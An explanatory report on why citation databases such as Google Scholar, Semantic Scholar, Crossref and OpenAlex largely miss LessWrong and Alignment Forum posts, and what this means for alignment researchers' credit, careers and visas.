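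Analysts can sometimes use the overlap between two independent lists to estimate how many papers both have missed, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations. If one list has *n*₁ papers, the other has *n*₂ and *m* papers appear on both, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. If, for example, 1,500 of the 2,300 conference papers also appeared among the 4,000 in the citation-based database, the estimate would be about 6,100 papers. An analyst could do this with the published lists, but the method assumes that every work has some chance of appearing on each list. Forum posts have no chance of appearing in the conference count, so even an accurate estimate would leave them out.

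### A network built with the help of the forums

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, covers 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students began with landmark papers from 2015 to 2025 and searched for more on X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar. They then checked their selection against four expert lists, including LessWrong's "Best Of" page on AI safety.

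The corpus was meant to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, so forum readers influenced which papers entered it, but forum posts themselves were not counted. An idea that LessWrong readers valued could enter the network if someone had written it up as a paper, but a researcher whose influence came entirely from posts could not.

In their network of authors, a paper with *n* authors adds a link of weight 1/√(*n* − 1) between each pair. Each link has a weight of 1 for a two-author paper and 0.1 for a 101-author paper. This reduces but does not remove the influence of papers with very long author lists, because each author of the 101-author paper has 100 such links, with a combined weight of 10.

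More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. To find the people who connected the others, the students measured betweenness centrality, or how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Many of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

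Differences in how many papers people wrote could explain part of this result. Someone with many papers in the corpus will tend to have both more affiliations and more connections. Someone with only one paper cannot have changed affiliation between papers. Comparing authors with the same number of papers would show how much changing affiliation adds.

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had more papers than any other institution, but universities were more central in the institutional network. Commenters questioned whether this would hold in a larger corpus. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole corpus. They suspected that adding every paper from the published lists of such programmes would give a total of about 400 to 500, many of them not among the original 200. Fellows in these programmes may also list their university as their affiliation,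 which would credit the university for work that a fellowship organised and a company researcher supervised. The students accepted that this could inflate the role of universities and said they would check.

Another commenter suggested using citations, noting that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. The students replied that they had considered this, but that older papers have had longer to collect citations and a citation can express criticism as well as approval, whereas co-authorship is public and easier to interpret. Co-authorship is a sensible choice for studying collaboration, but the resulting network shows little about influence, which on the forums often spreads through posts and comments with a single author.

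### Comparing topic shares

If conferences overlook theoretical work, it should make up a much smaller share of conference papers than of a corpus that includes the forums. At first sight, the difference is almost 27-fold. Agent foundations accounts for 27 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, or 1.2%. In the joint corpus that Kirchner and colleagues clustered in 2022, alignment foundations accounts for 988 of 3,201 documents, or 31%.

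The dates alone make this a poor comparison. The joint corpus ends in March 2022, but 2,113 of the conference papers (91%) are from 2024 or later, and only 114 are from 2019 to 2022. If all 27 agent foundations papers had appeared in those four years, their share for the period would have been 24%, not far from the 2022 figure. They almost certainly did not all appear then, but one can't tell from the overall share of 1.2%.

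A topic's share can also fall sharply while its output stays the same. The number of safety papers at these conferences grew from 48 in 2022 to 999 in 2026, so a topic with five papers in each of those years would have fallen from 10% to 0.5%. *Whose Safety?* found a similar fall in the share of papers on agent foundations. It counted only papers at both dates, so the way databases treat posts cannot explain that decline.

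The definitions also differ. In the conference count, a language model applied a written category called agent foundations, whereas alignment foundations was a cluster that the 2022 team computed and then named. That cluster included general attempts to clarify the field's concepts, which the conference classifier might have put under strategy, scalable oversight or no safety topic. An informal style may also have placed some posts in the cluster.

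The two corpora also had very different inclusion criteria. Kirchner and colleagues included even short notes and single parts of longer series from the Alignment Forum, while the three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. Theorists may rarely submit, reviewers may reject their work more often, or a typical post may contain less than a paper. Each of these would widen the gap, but only more frequent rejection would mean that conferences were turning away finished theoretical research.

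A fairer comparison would use the same years and categories for both sources. The conference team has published its classification prompt, so an analyst could apply it to Alignment Forum posts from 2019 to 2026 and compare the topic shares year by year. Merging posts that belong to one series would reduce the difference in size between posts and papers. Checking which posts later became papers would show how much of the theory reached a conference.

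The absolute numbers are more informative than the shares, because growth elsewhere in the field does not change them. The conference count includes 27 papers on agent foundations over almost eight years. If only one in ten of the 988 documents in the 2022 cluster were about agent foundations in the same sense and as substantial as a paper, the cluster would contain about 99 such works, all from before April 2022. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and measuring the actual share would require reading a sample of the cluster.

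## How citation databases find documents and why they miss forum posts

A citation database can record a forum post only if its collection methods reach the post. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar find some of their documents by crawling the web, while Crossref and OpenAlex depend mostly on records that publishers and repositories supply. Neither method works well for forum posts.

### Databases that crawl the web

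Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic writing, finds articles with software that visits websites. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles, such as papers, technical reports, dissertations and preprints. Visitors must also be able to see the full text or a complete abstract without signing in or clicking anything. Forum posts meet the access requirement because anyone can read them, but LessWrong probably fails the content requirement because it covers many subjects besides alignment. The Alignment Forum is a borderline case, since its posts range from technical results to informal notes.

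After the crawler finds a page, a program has to work out its title, authors and date. A site can supply these in meta tags, which are lines in a page's code that readers don't see. Google requires a tag for each of the three, such as "citation_title", "citation_author" and "citation_publication_date". If any is missing, Google ignores the rest and guesses from the layout, taking the largest text at the top of the page as the title.

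To extract references, the program looks for a numbered list of formal citations, without commentary, in a section headed "References" or "Bibliography". It is therefore unlikely to treat links in the text of a forum post as references. Google Scholar could list a post and count the papers that cite it without counting the post's citations of other works.

A simpler option for individual authors is to upload a PDF with a clear title, a list of authors and a bibliography to their own website. Google's crawler should normally find it within several weeks. This puts the PDF in the index, but not the forum post.

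Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, depends even more on PDFs. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 50 sources, including publishers, arXiv, Crossref and the institute's own web crawler. In January 2023 the database held about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links.

Most sources supply little more than a paper's title, authors, venue and date, so Semantic Scholar extracts the references from the PDF. One program recovers the words and their order. An image-recognition model then marks regions of each page, such as paragraphs and tables, and another model labels pieces of text as titles, authors or bibliography entries. The software compares each entry's title and authors with the papers in the database, and records a citation if the match is close enough.

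A forum post normally has no PDF for this process to read. According to Semantic Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions* in July 2023, the database focused on journal articles. Authors who had claimed their author page could submit a link to a public PDF, but there was no guarantee that the software could process it. The instructions included no equivalent way to submit a web page.

### Databases built from supplied records

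Crossref, a membership organisation that registers DOIs, relies on its members, usually publishers, to deposit records of documents and does not search for documents itself. Members can include a list of references in each record.

Web pages can qualify for a Crossref DOI. Crossref's *Introduction to posted content (includes preprints)* covers preprints and other material on a "stewarded host platform", meaning one whose owner maintains what it hosts. The owner must pay annual membership dues and a fee for each record, label each preprint as not formally published, and give every version a new DOI. If Crossref notifies the owner that a journal has published the work, the owner has seven days to link the two records.

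In June 2025, Crossref's *Scholarly blogs and their place in the research nexus* acknowledged that the scholarly record had left out most blogs. Crossref's staff had registered their own blog posts by hand for a few months and found the work laborious and error-prone. They then turned to Rogue Scholar, an archive that collects posts from a blog's feed and registers DOIs for them.

A year later, Crossref's *Schema 5.5 now available* introduced "blog" as a type of posted content. Rogue Scholar adopted it within days. Front Matter's *Rogue Scholar supports Crossref schema 5.5* (2026) explained that the new type makes blog posts easier to cite, because styles such as APA format them differently from preprints. The change gives forum posts a more suitable category, but someone still has to register them, pay the fees and arrange for their preservation.

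OpenAlex, a free database of more than 320 million works, combines records from many sources. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists Crossref, PubMed, arXiv and thousands of university repositories, along with more than 50 million open-access PDFs. New records come primarily from Crossref, which registers DOIs, so a forum post without a DOI can't enter the database by the most common route.

OpenAlex can also add documents that have no DOI. According to its *Works Overview*, a record that matches no existing work can become a new one if it has either a permanent identifier or a usable title. The record still has to come from a source that OpenAlex collects. OpenAlex's *Repositories* explains that a repository makes its records available through OAI-PMH, a standard protocol for sharing records between programs. The Alignment Forum's team could in principle set up such a service. OpenAlex also started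 from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued catalogue built largely by crawling the web, so a few posts may have entered that way.

OpenAlex's software takes a work's references from the supplied record and, for open-access works, from the PDF. It tries to match each reference to a work by DOI, then by other details such as the title. According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, it drops references to works that are not in the database. In *Help*, a message to an OpenAlex discussion group, a user compared a document's printed references with OpenAlex's list and found that the references to websites had no match.

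### The four kinds of citation

Papers and forum posts can each cite both papers and posts. The table shows what each database needs in order to record these citations.

| Citation | Google Scholar | Semantic Scholar | OpenAlex | Crossref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper to paper | A readable reference list | A matching bibliography entry | Records of both papers and a match | Deposited references and DOIs for both |
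| Paper to post | An entry for the post | A record of the post, usually from a PDF copy | A record of the post | A DOI for the post |
| Post to paper | An indexed post with a readable reference list | A PDF copy of the post | A record of the post that includes its references | A registered post with deposited references |
| Post to post | Entries for both posts and a readable reference list | PDF copies of both posts | Records of both posts and the citing post's references | DOIs for both and deposited references |

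All four databases routinely record citations between papers, although they miss some. They record citations from papers to posts, from posts to papers, and between posts only in exceptional cases, when someone has prepared the posts.

Google Scholar is more flexible about the cited document, because it can list a work it has found only in other papers' references, with the label "[CITATION]". A post could therefore have a citation count on Google Scholar even if Google had never indexed its text. The label can also appear on a work that is online. In *Google Scholar is not picking up articles*, invisibledragon complained that a journal's articles had this label even after repeated metadata checks.

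According to Crossref's *What is posted content?*, its citation service flags references that come from posted content, which distinguishes them from references in journals. If the forums registered their posts with Crossref, an analyst could include or exclude citations from those posts.

The forum's own software is the best source for citations between posts. An answer in *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles* said that LessWrong had no live ranking, but pointed to a one-time analysis from late 2023 that ranked posts by pingbacks, which are automatic records of links from other posts.

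If three papers and ten posts cite the same forum post, its citation count in a database depends on which documents the database contains and how it extracts references.

| Rule | From papers | From posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited post has no record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The cited post has a record, but the ten citing posts do not | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Every post has a record, but the software does not read links in the text | 3 | 0 | 3 |
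| The forum counts links between its own posts | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Every post has a record with complete references | 3 | 10 | 13 |

OpenAlex and Crossref would normally record no citations for the post, while Google Scholar might record three. Registering every forum post would not raise the citation count above three unless someone also supplied the posts' references.

OpenAlex may count fewer than three citations to a forum post that three papers cite. Suppose the first paper gives the post's DOI, the second gives only its title and author, and the third puts a bare link in a footnote. OpenAlex would probably match the first, might match the second, and would miss the third if its software read only the reference list.

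Adding posts without their citations could also distort the scores of papers. OpenAlex calculates a figure called field-weighted citation impact, which is

citations received / citations expected

The expected number is the average for works of the same type, year and subfield. Suppose 100 preprints from the same year and subfield average 10 citations, so a preprint with 10 citations scores 1. If OpenAlex then added 100 forum posts to that group, classed them as preprints and found no citations to them, the average would fall to 5 and the same preprint would score 2. Treating posts as a separate type would prevent this.

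### What users have found in Google Scholar

The evidence that Google Scholar indexes forum posts is anecdotal. In an undated EA Forum discussion, a user noticed that Google Scholar listed some of the forum's posts, a number of them under the wrong titles. Another user, who worked in search engine optimisation, searched for everything from the forum's web address and found about 48 results.

The number of results from a Google Scholar "site:" search is a poor measure of coverage. Google warns that the search covers only the main version of each work and usually estimates the total from a small part of the index. It recommends searching for several dozen titles from the site instead. An analyst could do this with a random sample of Alignment Forum posts. If none of *n* titles appeared, the index would probably contain no more than about 3/*n* of the forum's posts, or 5% for 60 titles.

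Participants in the EA Forum discussion disagreed about how the posts came to be indexed. The search specialist thought Google had recognised them as scholarly but had to guess their titles because the pages lacked the right tags. Another user thought Google had found them through citations in academic papers, including the user's own. Each explanation may be right for some posts.

The wrong titles could also help explain why there were so few results. Google often treats documents with the same title as duplicates. If its software wrongly records a site's name as the title of every page, Google may leave most of those pages out.

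There is even less evidence about the Alignment Forum. In a LessWrong discussion, probably from late 2019, one author reported that Google Scholar had indexed the Alignment Forum copy of at least one of their posts. The entry listed no citations, so the author thought the post had probably been indexed because of its formatting. This account shows that Google Scholar did not exclude the site completely, but not how many other posts it had indexed.

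The clearest account of success concerns gwern.net, the personal site of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. In the same discussion, Gwern described adding citation tags to the site the week before and waiting to see whether they would work. In a later LessWrong discussion, from about 2023, Gwern reported that the site had eventually appeared in Google Scholar. Gwern had copied about ten tags, including the three that Google requires, from websites by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen that were already in the index, and did not know which of the tags had worked.

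This is also an anecdote, since it involves one site and no comparison. It is consistent with Google's instructions, but it might not apply to LessWrong, because Gwern's site consists largely of long, researched essays and more plausibly counts as primarily scholarly.

Adding the tags to a forum takes little programming, because the site already stores each post's title, author and date. A developer of the EA Forum had the code ready but worried that Google might treat tags on unscholarly posts as spam. The search specialist was more than 90% confident that Google would ignore unsuitable posts, based on experience rather than any published rule. The developer had some reason to worry, because Google warns in its guidelines that it may exclude content from sites that break its rules.

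No one in the EA Forum discussion confirmed that the code had gone live. In the later LessWrong discussion, participants still saw no easy way to cite posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and one did not know how to get the posts into Google Scholar. It is therefore unconfirmed whether either site now supplies citation tags. To check, a reader can search the page source of several posts for "citation_title", "citation_author" and "citation_publication_date".

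### How posts in a database still lose citations

A database may miss some of a post's citations even if it has a record of the post. Many forum authors use pseudonyms, and Google's tags would list a post under its author's username. If a paper cites the post under the author's real name, software that compares titles and authors may fail to match the citation to the post.

Even if a database credits citations to a forum post, it may not credit them to the post's author. OpenAlex groups works by author using names, co-authors, affiliations, topics, citations and ORCID, an identifier that researchers can register. It has little information for matching a pseudonymous post with one author and no affiliation, so the researcher's main record may omit the post.

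Databases can also miss citations when a post is edited. According to Google, changes to a document already in the index usually take six to nine months to appear, and may take several years on very large sites. If an author retitles a post, citations that use the new title may not match the old entry.

Crossref avoids this ambiguity by requiring a new DOI for each version, but forum authors can edit a post as often as they like. A forum that registered its posts would have to decide which edits create a new version. Reversing the main conclusion presumably would, unlike correcting a spelling mistake. The forum would also need a policy on withdrawn posts, because Crossref expects a removed preprint's DOI to lead to a page with the title, the authors and a short explanation.

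Citations can also be split between a post and the paper it later became. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* says that Google groups versions of a work and pools their citations. *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar* says that documents with very similar content count as the same work, even on different sites. Google may therefore merge the identical copies of a post on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong. It is less likely to connect a post to its paper version if the author thoroughly rewrote the text.

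A change of title is a particular problem for Semantic Scholar. Kinney and colleagues explain that its software groups papers with similar titles, then looks for duplicates within each group. If a post and its paper have entirely different titles, the software will probably never compare them. OpenAlex would have similar trouble because, without a shared identifier, it relies on titles and authors' names.

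Merging the versions correctly requires the lists of citing works as well as the totals. If *A* is the set of works that cite the post and *B* is the set that cite the paper, the combined count is

|*A* ∪ *B*| = |*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|

Suppose three papers cite the post and 20 cite its later arXiv version, with two papers citing both. The correct total is 21, but adding the two counts gives 23, and using only the arXiv record gives 20. The arXiv record misses only one paper here because most of the papers cite the arXiv version. It would miss many more for work that people mainly cite in its web form, as they probably did with the Transformer Circuits articles.

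### Counting papers that cite forum posts

No one appears to have published a count of how often academic papers cite lesswrong.com or alignmentforum.org. An analyst could make one by searching the papers' references for links to those sites, even if no database indexes the posts.

*How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (2017), published on the London School of Economics (LSE) Impact Blog, offers a precedent. It used April 2017 data from Scopus, a commercial citation database, to examine where academic works had cited LSE blog posts. It also drew on interviews with academics who regularly cited the blogs, several of whom called themselves only "sporadic readers". The Internet Archive's citation graph, described in *Refcat* (2021), might be another starting point, since its developers recognised that papers cite web links as well as other papers.

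An analyst counting citations of forum posts would first need a set of papers chosen without regard to whether they cite the forums. The 2,328 safety papers counted at three machine-learning conferences would work. A list compiled with help from LessWrong readers would probably give too high a figure.

The analyst would then search the full text of each paper, including footnotes, for the addresses of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong. LaTeX source is better to search than PDF, because a PDF may break a long address across two lines. The search should also cover the forums' names, since some references give only a title and "Alignment Forum", without an address. The analyst would identify each post by the code in its address, so that copies on different sites count as one post.

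Automated searches miss some references, so the analyst should also read a random sample of the papers. Suppose this reading finds 25 papers that cite a post, and the search had found 20 of them. The search's estimated recall is then 80%. If it found 160 such papers in the whole collection, the estimated true number is 160/0.8, or 200. Because the recall estimate rests on only 25 papers, the true number could plausibly be from about 175 to 265, so a larger sample would be worth the effort.

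The results should include the share of papers that cite at least one post and the number of papers that cite each post. They should count authors' references to their own posts separately, because these are weak evidence of how far the work has spread. They should also separate alignment posts from other LessWrong posts, because a paper might link to a book review or an essay on statistics.

Searching only conference papers might understate how often researchers cite forum posts if authors leave out those citations because they expect reviewers to object. Running the same search on arXiv preprints would show whether preprints cite posts more often. For papers that exist in both forms, comparing the reference lists would show whether authors removed forum posts before publication.

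## What missing citations do to credit and careers

A researcher who publishes on a forum can lose out in three ways. Citations to the post may be missing from the researcher's record, someone else may get credit for the idea, and an employer, funder or visa officer who wants publications may find none. These losses do not always occur together. A well-known forum writer may have an almost empty Google Scholar profile, and an engineer with no publications may still get a research job.

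### The citation record

The *h*-index, a common summary of a citation record, is the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* works with at least *h* citations each. Suppose a researcher has four papers with 9, 6, 4 and 2 citations, and two forum posts that other papers have cited 8 and 5 times. In a database that omits the posts, the researcher has 21 citations and an *h*-index of 3, instead of 34 and 4.

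Unrecorded citations from posts to papers also matter. In the example, counting two such citations to the least-cited paper would raise the *h*-index to 4, even without including the researcher's own posts.

Missing citations matter more when an evaluator compares forum writers with machine-learning researchers in general than when comparing them with each other, because all forum writers lose citations.

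One author's personal account is the evidence on what authors gain by moving their work to a citable format. *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum discussions involving the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, includes another author's description of putting three pieces of forum work on arXiv. The first received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more after that. Google had not yet indexed any citations to the other two, posted the year before.

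That account does not show how many citations the same work would have received as forum posts. Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) is an essay by an AI professor who wants safety researchers to publish academically. In the discussion under it, apparently the same person who gave that account said that two of these papers were "very significantly rewritten and expanded". The citations could reflect the better text, the wider audience or the database's coverage.

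### Who had the idea first

A researcher who never finds a post may work out the same idea independently and get the credit for it. Another may know the post but cite a better-known paper, or leave the post out because reviewers might not take a forum seriously. *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* (Radu and Rocher, 2026) argues that researchers who cite famous names and overlook original sources credit the wrong people, and that this harms underrepresented researchers most. The argument is about scholarship in general and plausibly extends to forum writers without a university affiliation, but the paper has no data on that group.

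One commenter on *Publish or perish* warned that people who write up ideas only on LessWrong risk having them stolen, because of how academic prestige works. The commenter gave no example. Krueger suspected that staying off the academic record could also benefit a researcher, because newcomers would have to talk to the area's existing researchers and stronger competitors might never turn up. Another participant objected that newcomers only have to follow a link to read the posts. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of people's behaviour, not necessarily their motive.

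A dispute from April 2024 shows how a missing citation can deny researchers credit and how a forum discussion can correct the omission. Andy Arditi and colleagues had posted research on how language models refuse harmful requests. Hendrycks passed on a comment from Andy Zou, which said that a paper of theirs had already shown the same thing. Arditi responded to what looked like an accusation of duplicate work. According to Arditi, a sentence asking for a citation was added to the comment only after that response, in an unmarked edit. Arditi then called the request "highly reasonable", accepted the blame for the omission and added a section on related work.

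Another researcher pointed to their own Alignment Forum post, which was, as far as they could tell, the earliest work of its kind. They still considered the new post a real advance on both their own work and the paper. A search limited to papers would have missed this earlier post. The dispute also shows a weakness in using forums to establish who was first. Each post has a public date, but its author can change the text later, just as someone changed the comment.

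Academics also lose recognition when the AI safety community overlooks their work. One researcher in Dan H's discussions had helped run NeurIPS competitions on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. They complained that the safety community paid far more attention to the subject once a group associated with effective altruism had studied it. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism in Transformer, reports a similar complaint from language-processing researchers, who say that newcomers to interpretability neglect academic venues and reinvent existing methods.

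### What papers owe to posts

During the 2024 dispute, one participant argued that people should be free to post research updates without a thorough literature review. Hendrycks, who writes as Dan H, agreed, as long as the authors did not expect citations. He argued that a post with a "Citing this work" section presents itself as an academic product, and that its authors should not expect others to treat it as related work if they have not covered related work themselves. Otherwise there would be a "race to the bottom" where it made sense to post research notes every day. Someone could claim an idea with a hasty sketch, and whoever later developed it carefully would owe them a citation.

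The opposing view is that an idea deserves citation wherever it appears. Radu and Rocher's reasons for citing support this view, since they include placing a claim within existing research and letting readers scrutinise it. A reader who wants to trace an idea needs the reference even if the original post had no bibliography. Hendrycks's rule, taken literally, would also let an author present an idea borrowed from a poorly referenced post as new.

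The disagreement is easier to settle by asking whether the later author used the post. An author who used it should cite it, however careless the post's own references were. If the author reached the idea independently, the answer depends on how much searching colleagues can fairly expect. Hendrycks's rule is more reasonable in that case, because a post that names no related work is hard to find from the literature and hard to compare with it.

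People can disagree about whether a post has covered related work. In one exchange, Hendrycks asked for a more thorough related work section in a post by Alex Turner and colleagues, noting that empirical papers usually mention at least ten works. Another participant counted about ten in the post already, and Habryka found the level of comparison similar to that in papers Hendrycks had co-written. Turner explained that some of the discussion was in footnotes so that readers would reach the results sooner, then moved that discussion into an appendix and expanded it. Hendrycks acknowledged that he had commented quickly and overlooked a comparison in a footnote.

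Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team, suggested in the same exchange that posting on LessWrong is more like submitting to a journal than publishing a finished paper. A comment about a missing reference would then be part of the review, and the author could still fix the problem. Arnold conceded that LessWrong does too little to identify finished work. Under his analogy, an incomplete first version is excusable, but it is unclear when other researchers should start citing the post.

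Requiring a related-work section may not achieve much. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) recounts its author's 2022 campaign for such sections on the forums, which aimed to stop writers from rediscovering known results and to help them communicate with academics. Some writers resisted because they felt forced to share credit with academics, and others saw nothing of value in the academic literature. Drawing on several years of reviewing for conferences, the piece now argues that many related-work sections misrepresent the papers they cite, and that language models let people write them with even less reading. If so, Hendrycks's condition would sometimes reward writers for citing papers they had barely read.

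*Should you familiarize yourself with the literature*, an EA Forum post, suggests that people should feel free to write before they know the literature, but that it might be even better to read it afterwards and revise the draft before publishing.

### What employers and visa officers ask for

At least one large employer officially welcomes informal work. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. In one interpretability job advert, Anthropic asks for "a strong track record of scientific research (in any field)" and some work on interpretability. It does not require formal credentials, though about half of its technical staff have PhDs. Doctoral admissions committees, fellowship programmes and government safety institutes set their own criteria, and a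 company's hiring page is weak evidence of what those are.

The O-1A is a temporary US visa for people of "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics. According to *O-1 Beneficiaries* (2025), guidance from the US immigration agency USCIS, an officer first checks whether the person has won a major international award or meets at least three of eight criteria. The officer then weighs all the evidence together. Forum work could be relevant to four of the criteria.

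| Criterion | Evidence that USCIS accepts | Possible use of forum work |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly articles | Journal articles and published conference presentations | A post for specialists, if the forum passes as a professional publication |
| Major original contributions | High citation counts, expert letters, influential software or data | Expert letters that explain a post's influence |
| Judging others' work | Peer review, service on doctoral committees | Formal review for a workshop or journal, rather than forum comments |
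| Published material about the person | Substantial coverage in professional or major media | An article about a post, but not a brief citation |

The last column is an interpretation, since USCIS does not mention forum posts in its examples for these criteria. In academia, USCIS expects a scholarly article to be "normally peer-reviewed", with notes or a bibliography. Outside academia, an article should be written for "learned persons" in its field, so a forum post is more likely to qualify.

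An article can meet USCIS's scholarly articles criterion without any citations. Missing citations hurt an applicant more when they try to show a major contribution, or in the final assessment, where USCIS may give weight to a citation rate or *h*-index that is high for the field. The applicant has to provide evidence of how their numbers compare with others in the field, so a database that omits forum work could make a theorist look less influential than machine-learning colleagues.

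USCIS also accepts comparable evidence when a criterion does not readily apply to someone's occupation. A person in industry might offer a presentation at a major trade show instead of scholarly articles. But applicants cannot use comparable evidence just because they fail a criterion that does apply. An alignment researcher might struggle to argue that the scholarly articles criterion doesn't apply, because the field produces thousands of such articles.

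These rules are probably hardest on independent researchers. A high salary and a critical role at a distinguished organisation are two of the other criteria, so a senior employee of a well-known AI company could meet both without publishing anything. Someone living on small grants has fewer alternatives. A guide from IFP, a US policy institute, lists publishing academic papers and taking part in peer review first among the ways to strengthen an O-1A case.

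Even so, a lack of papers may not be the main obstacle to getting a visa. In *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US*, a Canadian alignment researcher with funding but no employer described having access to special visas that required a job, and a two-year option in London that might leave no way to stay afterwards. USCIS's *Extraordinary Ability* (2025) describes an immigrant petition that people can file for themselves without a job offer, though they must show sustained national or international acclaim. A stronger publication record could matter a great deal there.

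### What forums offer instead

Karma brings a LessWrong post readers, and enough of it also brings listeners, but citation databases don't record either audience. The podcast that carried a narration of Growiec's *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* covers every curated LessWrong post and every post with at least 125 karma.

Forum comments bring rapid criticism. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Publish or perish* argued that readers learn much more from posts than from journal articles in the same time, because experts discuss posts in public and articles in private. The participant recalled a proposal from about 2003 for a similar system in neuroscience, partly to give reviewers credit for their work. Forum comments give critics some credit, because the critic's name and karma appear beside the criticism.

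In LessWrong's annual review, users reassess older posts after the initial excitement has passed. The most successful posts appear in Best of LessWrong, which Arnold considered the closest thing the site has to a set of finished works. Selection resembles a prize from the forum's readers, but an academic committee would need someone to explain its value.

Forum writing can also build a reputation with people who award jobs and grants. Larks's reviews cover posts alongside papers for donors. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently hired for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. A good series of posts might make a researcher known to people who are hiring. Transformer also describes a small circle of funders, most prominently Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million to work on transformative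 AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. With so few funders, impressing a handful of well-informed people may help an applicant more than a long list of citations.

These rewards are hardest to use where evaluators don't know the forum or distrust it. Krueger, quoted by Transformer, wrote that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to regard its users as ignorant and overconfident. A pseudonymous author must also choose between revealing their identity and giving up the credit. *An Alignment Journal* promises that participation will be "credibly status-accruing", a benefit the organisers evidently think researchers need.

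People with other credentials can manage without papers more easily. One contributor to *Publish or perish* had worked on alignment full-time for two years, spending nearly half of that time on neuroscience, without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it. The contributor believed that more neuroscientists knew the ideas than if the same effort had gone into journal articles. When the contributor contacted authors about their papers, some said that hardly anyone else had read them so closely. Another participant replied that this was unusually energetic outreach by someone with a PhD, and that early-career researchers find it hard to be taken seriously without a record that is easier to assess. Both spoke from experience, and both may be right about the people they had in mind.

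### Missing evidence on careers

There is no systematic evidence that publishing on forums instead of in academic venues makes alignment researchers less likely to get jobs, grants, doctoral places or visas. There is also no systematic evidence that turning posts into papers improves their chances, or that high karma leads to funding. The official criteria show what can count in an application, but not how often it decides the outcome.

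Surveys have not filled this gap. AE Studio surveyed about 375 people, drawn from alignment researchers and the wider effective altruism community. The survey's listed subjects are demographics, personality traits and views on the community and its topics, not publishing decisions or their consequences.

A simple comparison of careers would not show whether publishing papers helps researchers get hired. Researchers with many papers are also more likely to have PhDs, supervisors and university jobs, any of which could help. Some people who publish only posts may already have secure funding and feel no need for papers. A better study would follow applicants to the same programme, record their papers and posts before the decision, and compare people with similar education and experience. An employer could also ask reviewers to rate otherwise identical applications that present the same work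 as either a forum post or an arXiv paper.

### The case against academic incentives

The compiler of the database of papers that Claude read thinks academic rewards are part of the problem. In this view, most people who write safety papers want to publish novel work that other academics will cite, because citations build a reputation and a reputation leads to enjoyable research jobs. Language models are so complex that they offer an almost endless supply of interesting projects, but few of these reduce the chance of a catastrophe. As the number of papers grows, the useful ones become harder to find.

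This judgement deserves some weight because the person who made it compiled a database of nearly 4,000 papers. However, the compiler was new to the field and had Claude read the papers, and nobody rated their usefulness against an agreed standard. The compiler also found the database helpful for planning new projects, so even a literature with many weak papers had practical uses.

Commenters on *Publish or perish* made similar complaints. One said that academics exaggerate the originality and importance of their results, chase fashionable topics and split their findings into too many papers. The same commenter thought that getting some projects into a machine-learning conference would at least halve the time left for research and for writing for fellow specialists. Krueger wanted funders to require legible outputs, but another participant pointed out that thousands of academics already face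 that requirement. The reply was that funders were not paying those academics to produce the right kind of work.

A different participant argued that individual researchers still publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a paper takes *c* hours to write, and its benefit is worth *b* hours to its author and *B* hours to everyone else. The author has a personal reason to write it only when *b* > *c*, but the field gains whenever *b* + *B* > *c*. For example, if a paper takes 100 hours to write, is worth 40 hours to its author and saves other researchers 90, the author loses 60 hours by writing it, but the field as a whole gains 30.

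Critics of academic incentives can accept this reasoning and still think *B* is often small. It could even be negative if a paper mainly adds to what others have to search. Supporters answer that writing for outsiders exposes weak work. The participant who made this argument believed peer reviewers would quickly reject some forum research as incomplete or as a repetition of work its authors had never heard of.

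Opinions about the value of academic safety research differ just as widely. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* cites the number of senior researchers in universities as evidence. One commenter guessed that people associated with effective altruism do about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and doubted that most academic supervisors have much insight into long-term alignment. These estimates depend on how much each person values particular research, which citation counts don't measure.

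## Attempts to make forum work citable

Researchers have tried to bring forum work into the academic record mainly by rewriting posts as arXiv preprints and, since 2026, by setting up a journal for alignment research. Both approaches create a new document that citation databases can process, but they don't make the original post any easier to record.

### The case for arXiv

A 2022 proposal on the Alignment Forum urged researchers to put more of their posts on arXiv. Its author expected that people searching for papers would find the work, colleagues could cite it more easily, and researchers would have a firmer claim to their contributions. The author also expected citations to accumulate where readers could see them, attracting more readers and further citations. The author conceded that most LessWrong posts don't belong on arXiv, and recommended arXiv mainly for posts that could interest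 people outside the forums.

The proposal also described the work as small, since in the easiest case a researcher would save the post as a PDF and submit it in less than an hour. One commenter with 28 papers on arXiv said a submission usually took less than 15 minutes. Those were presumably finished papers, so that figure doesn't include the time needed to turn a post into a paper.

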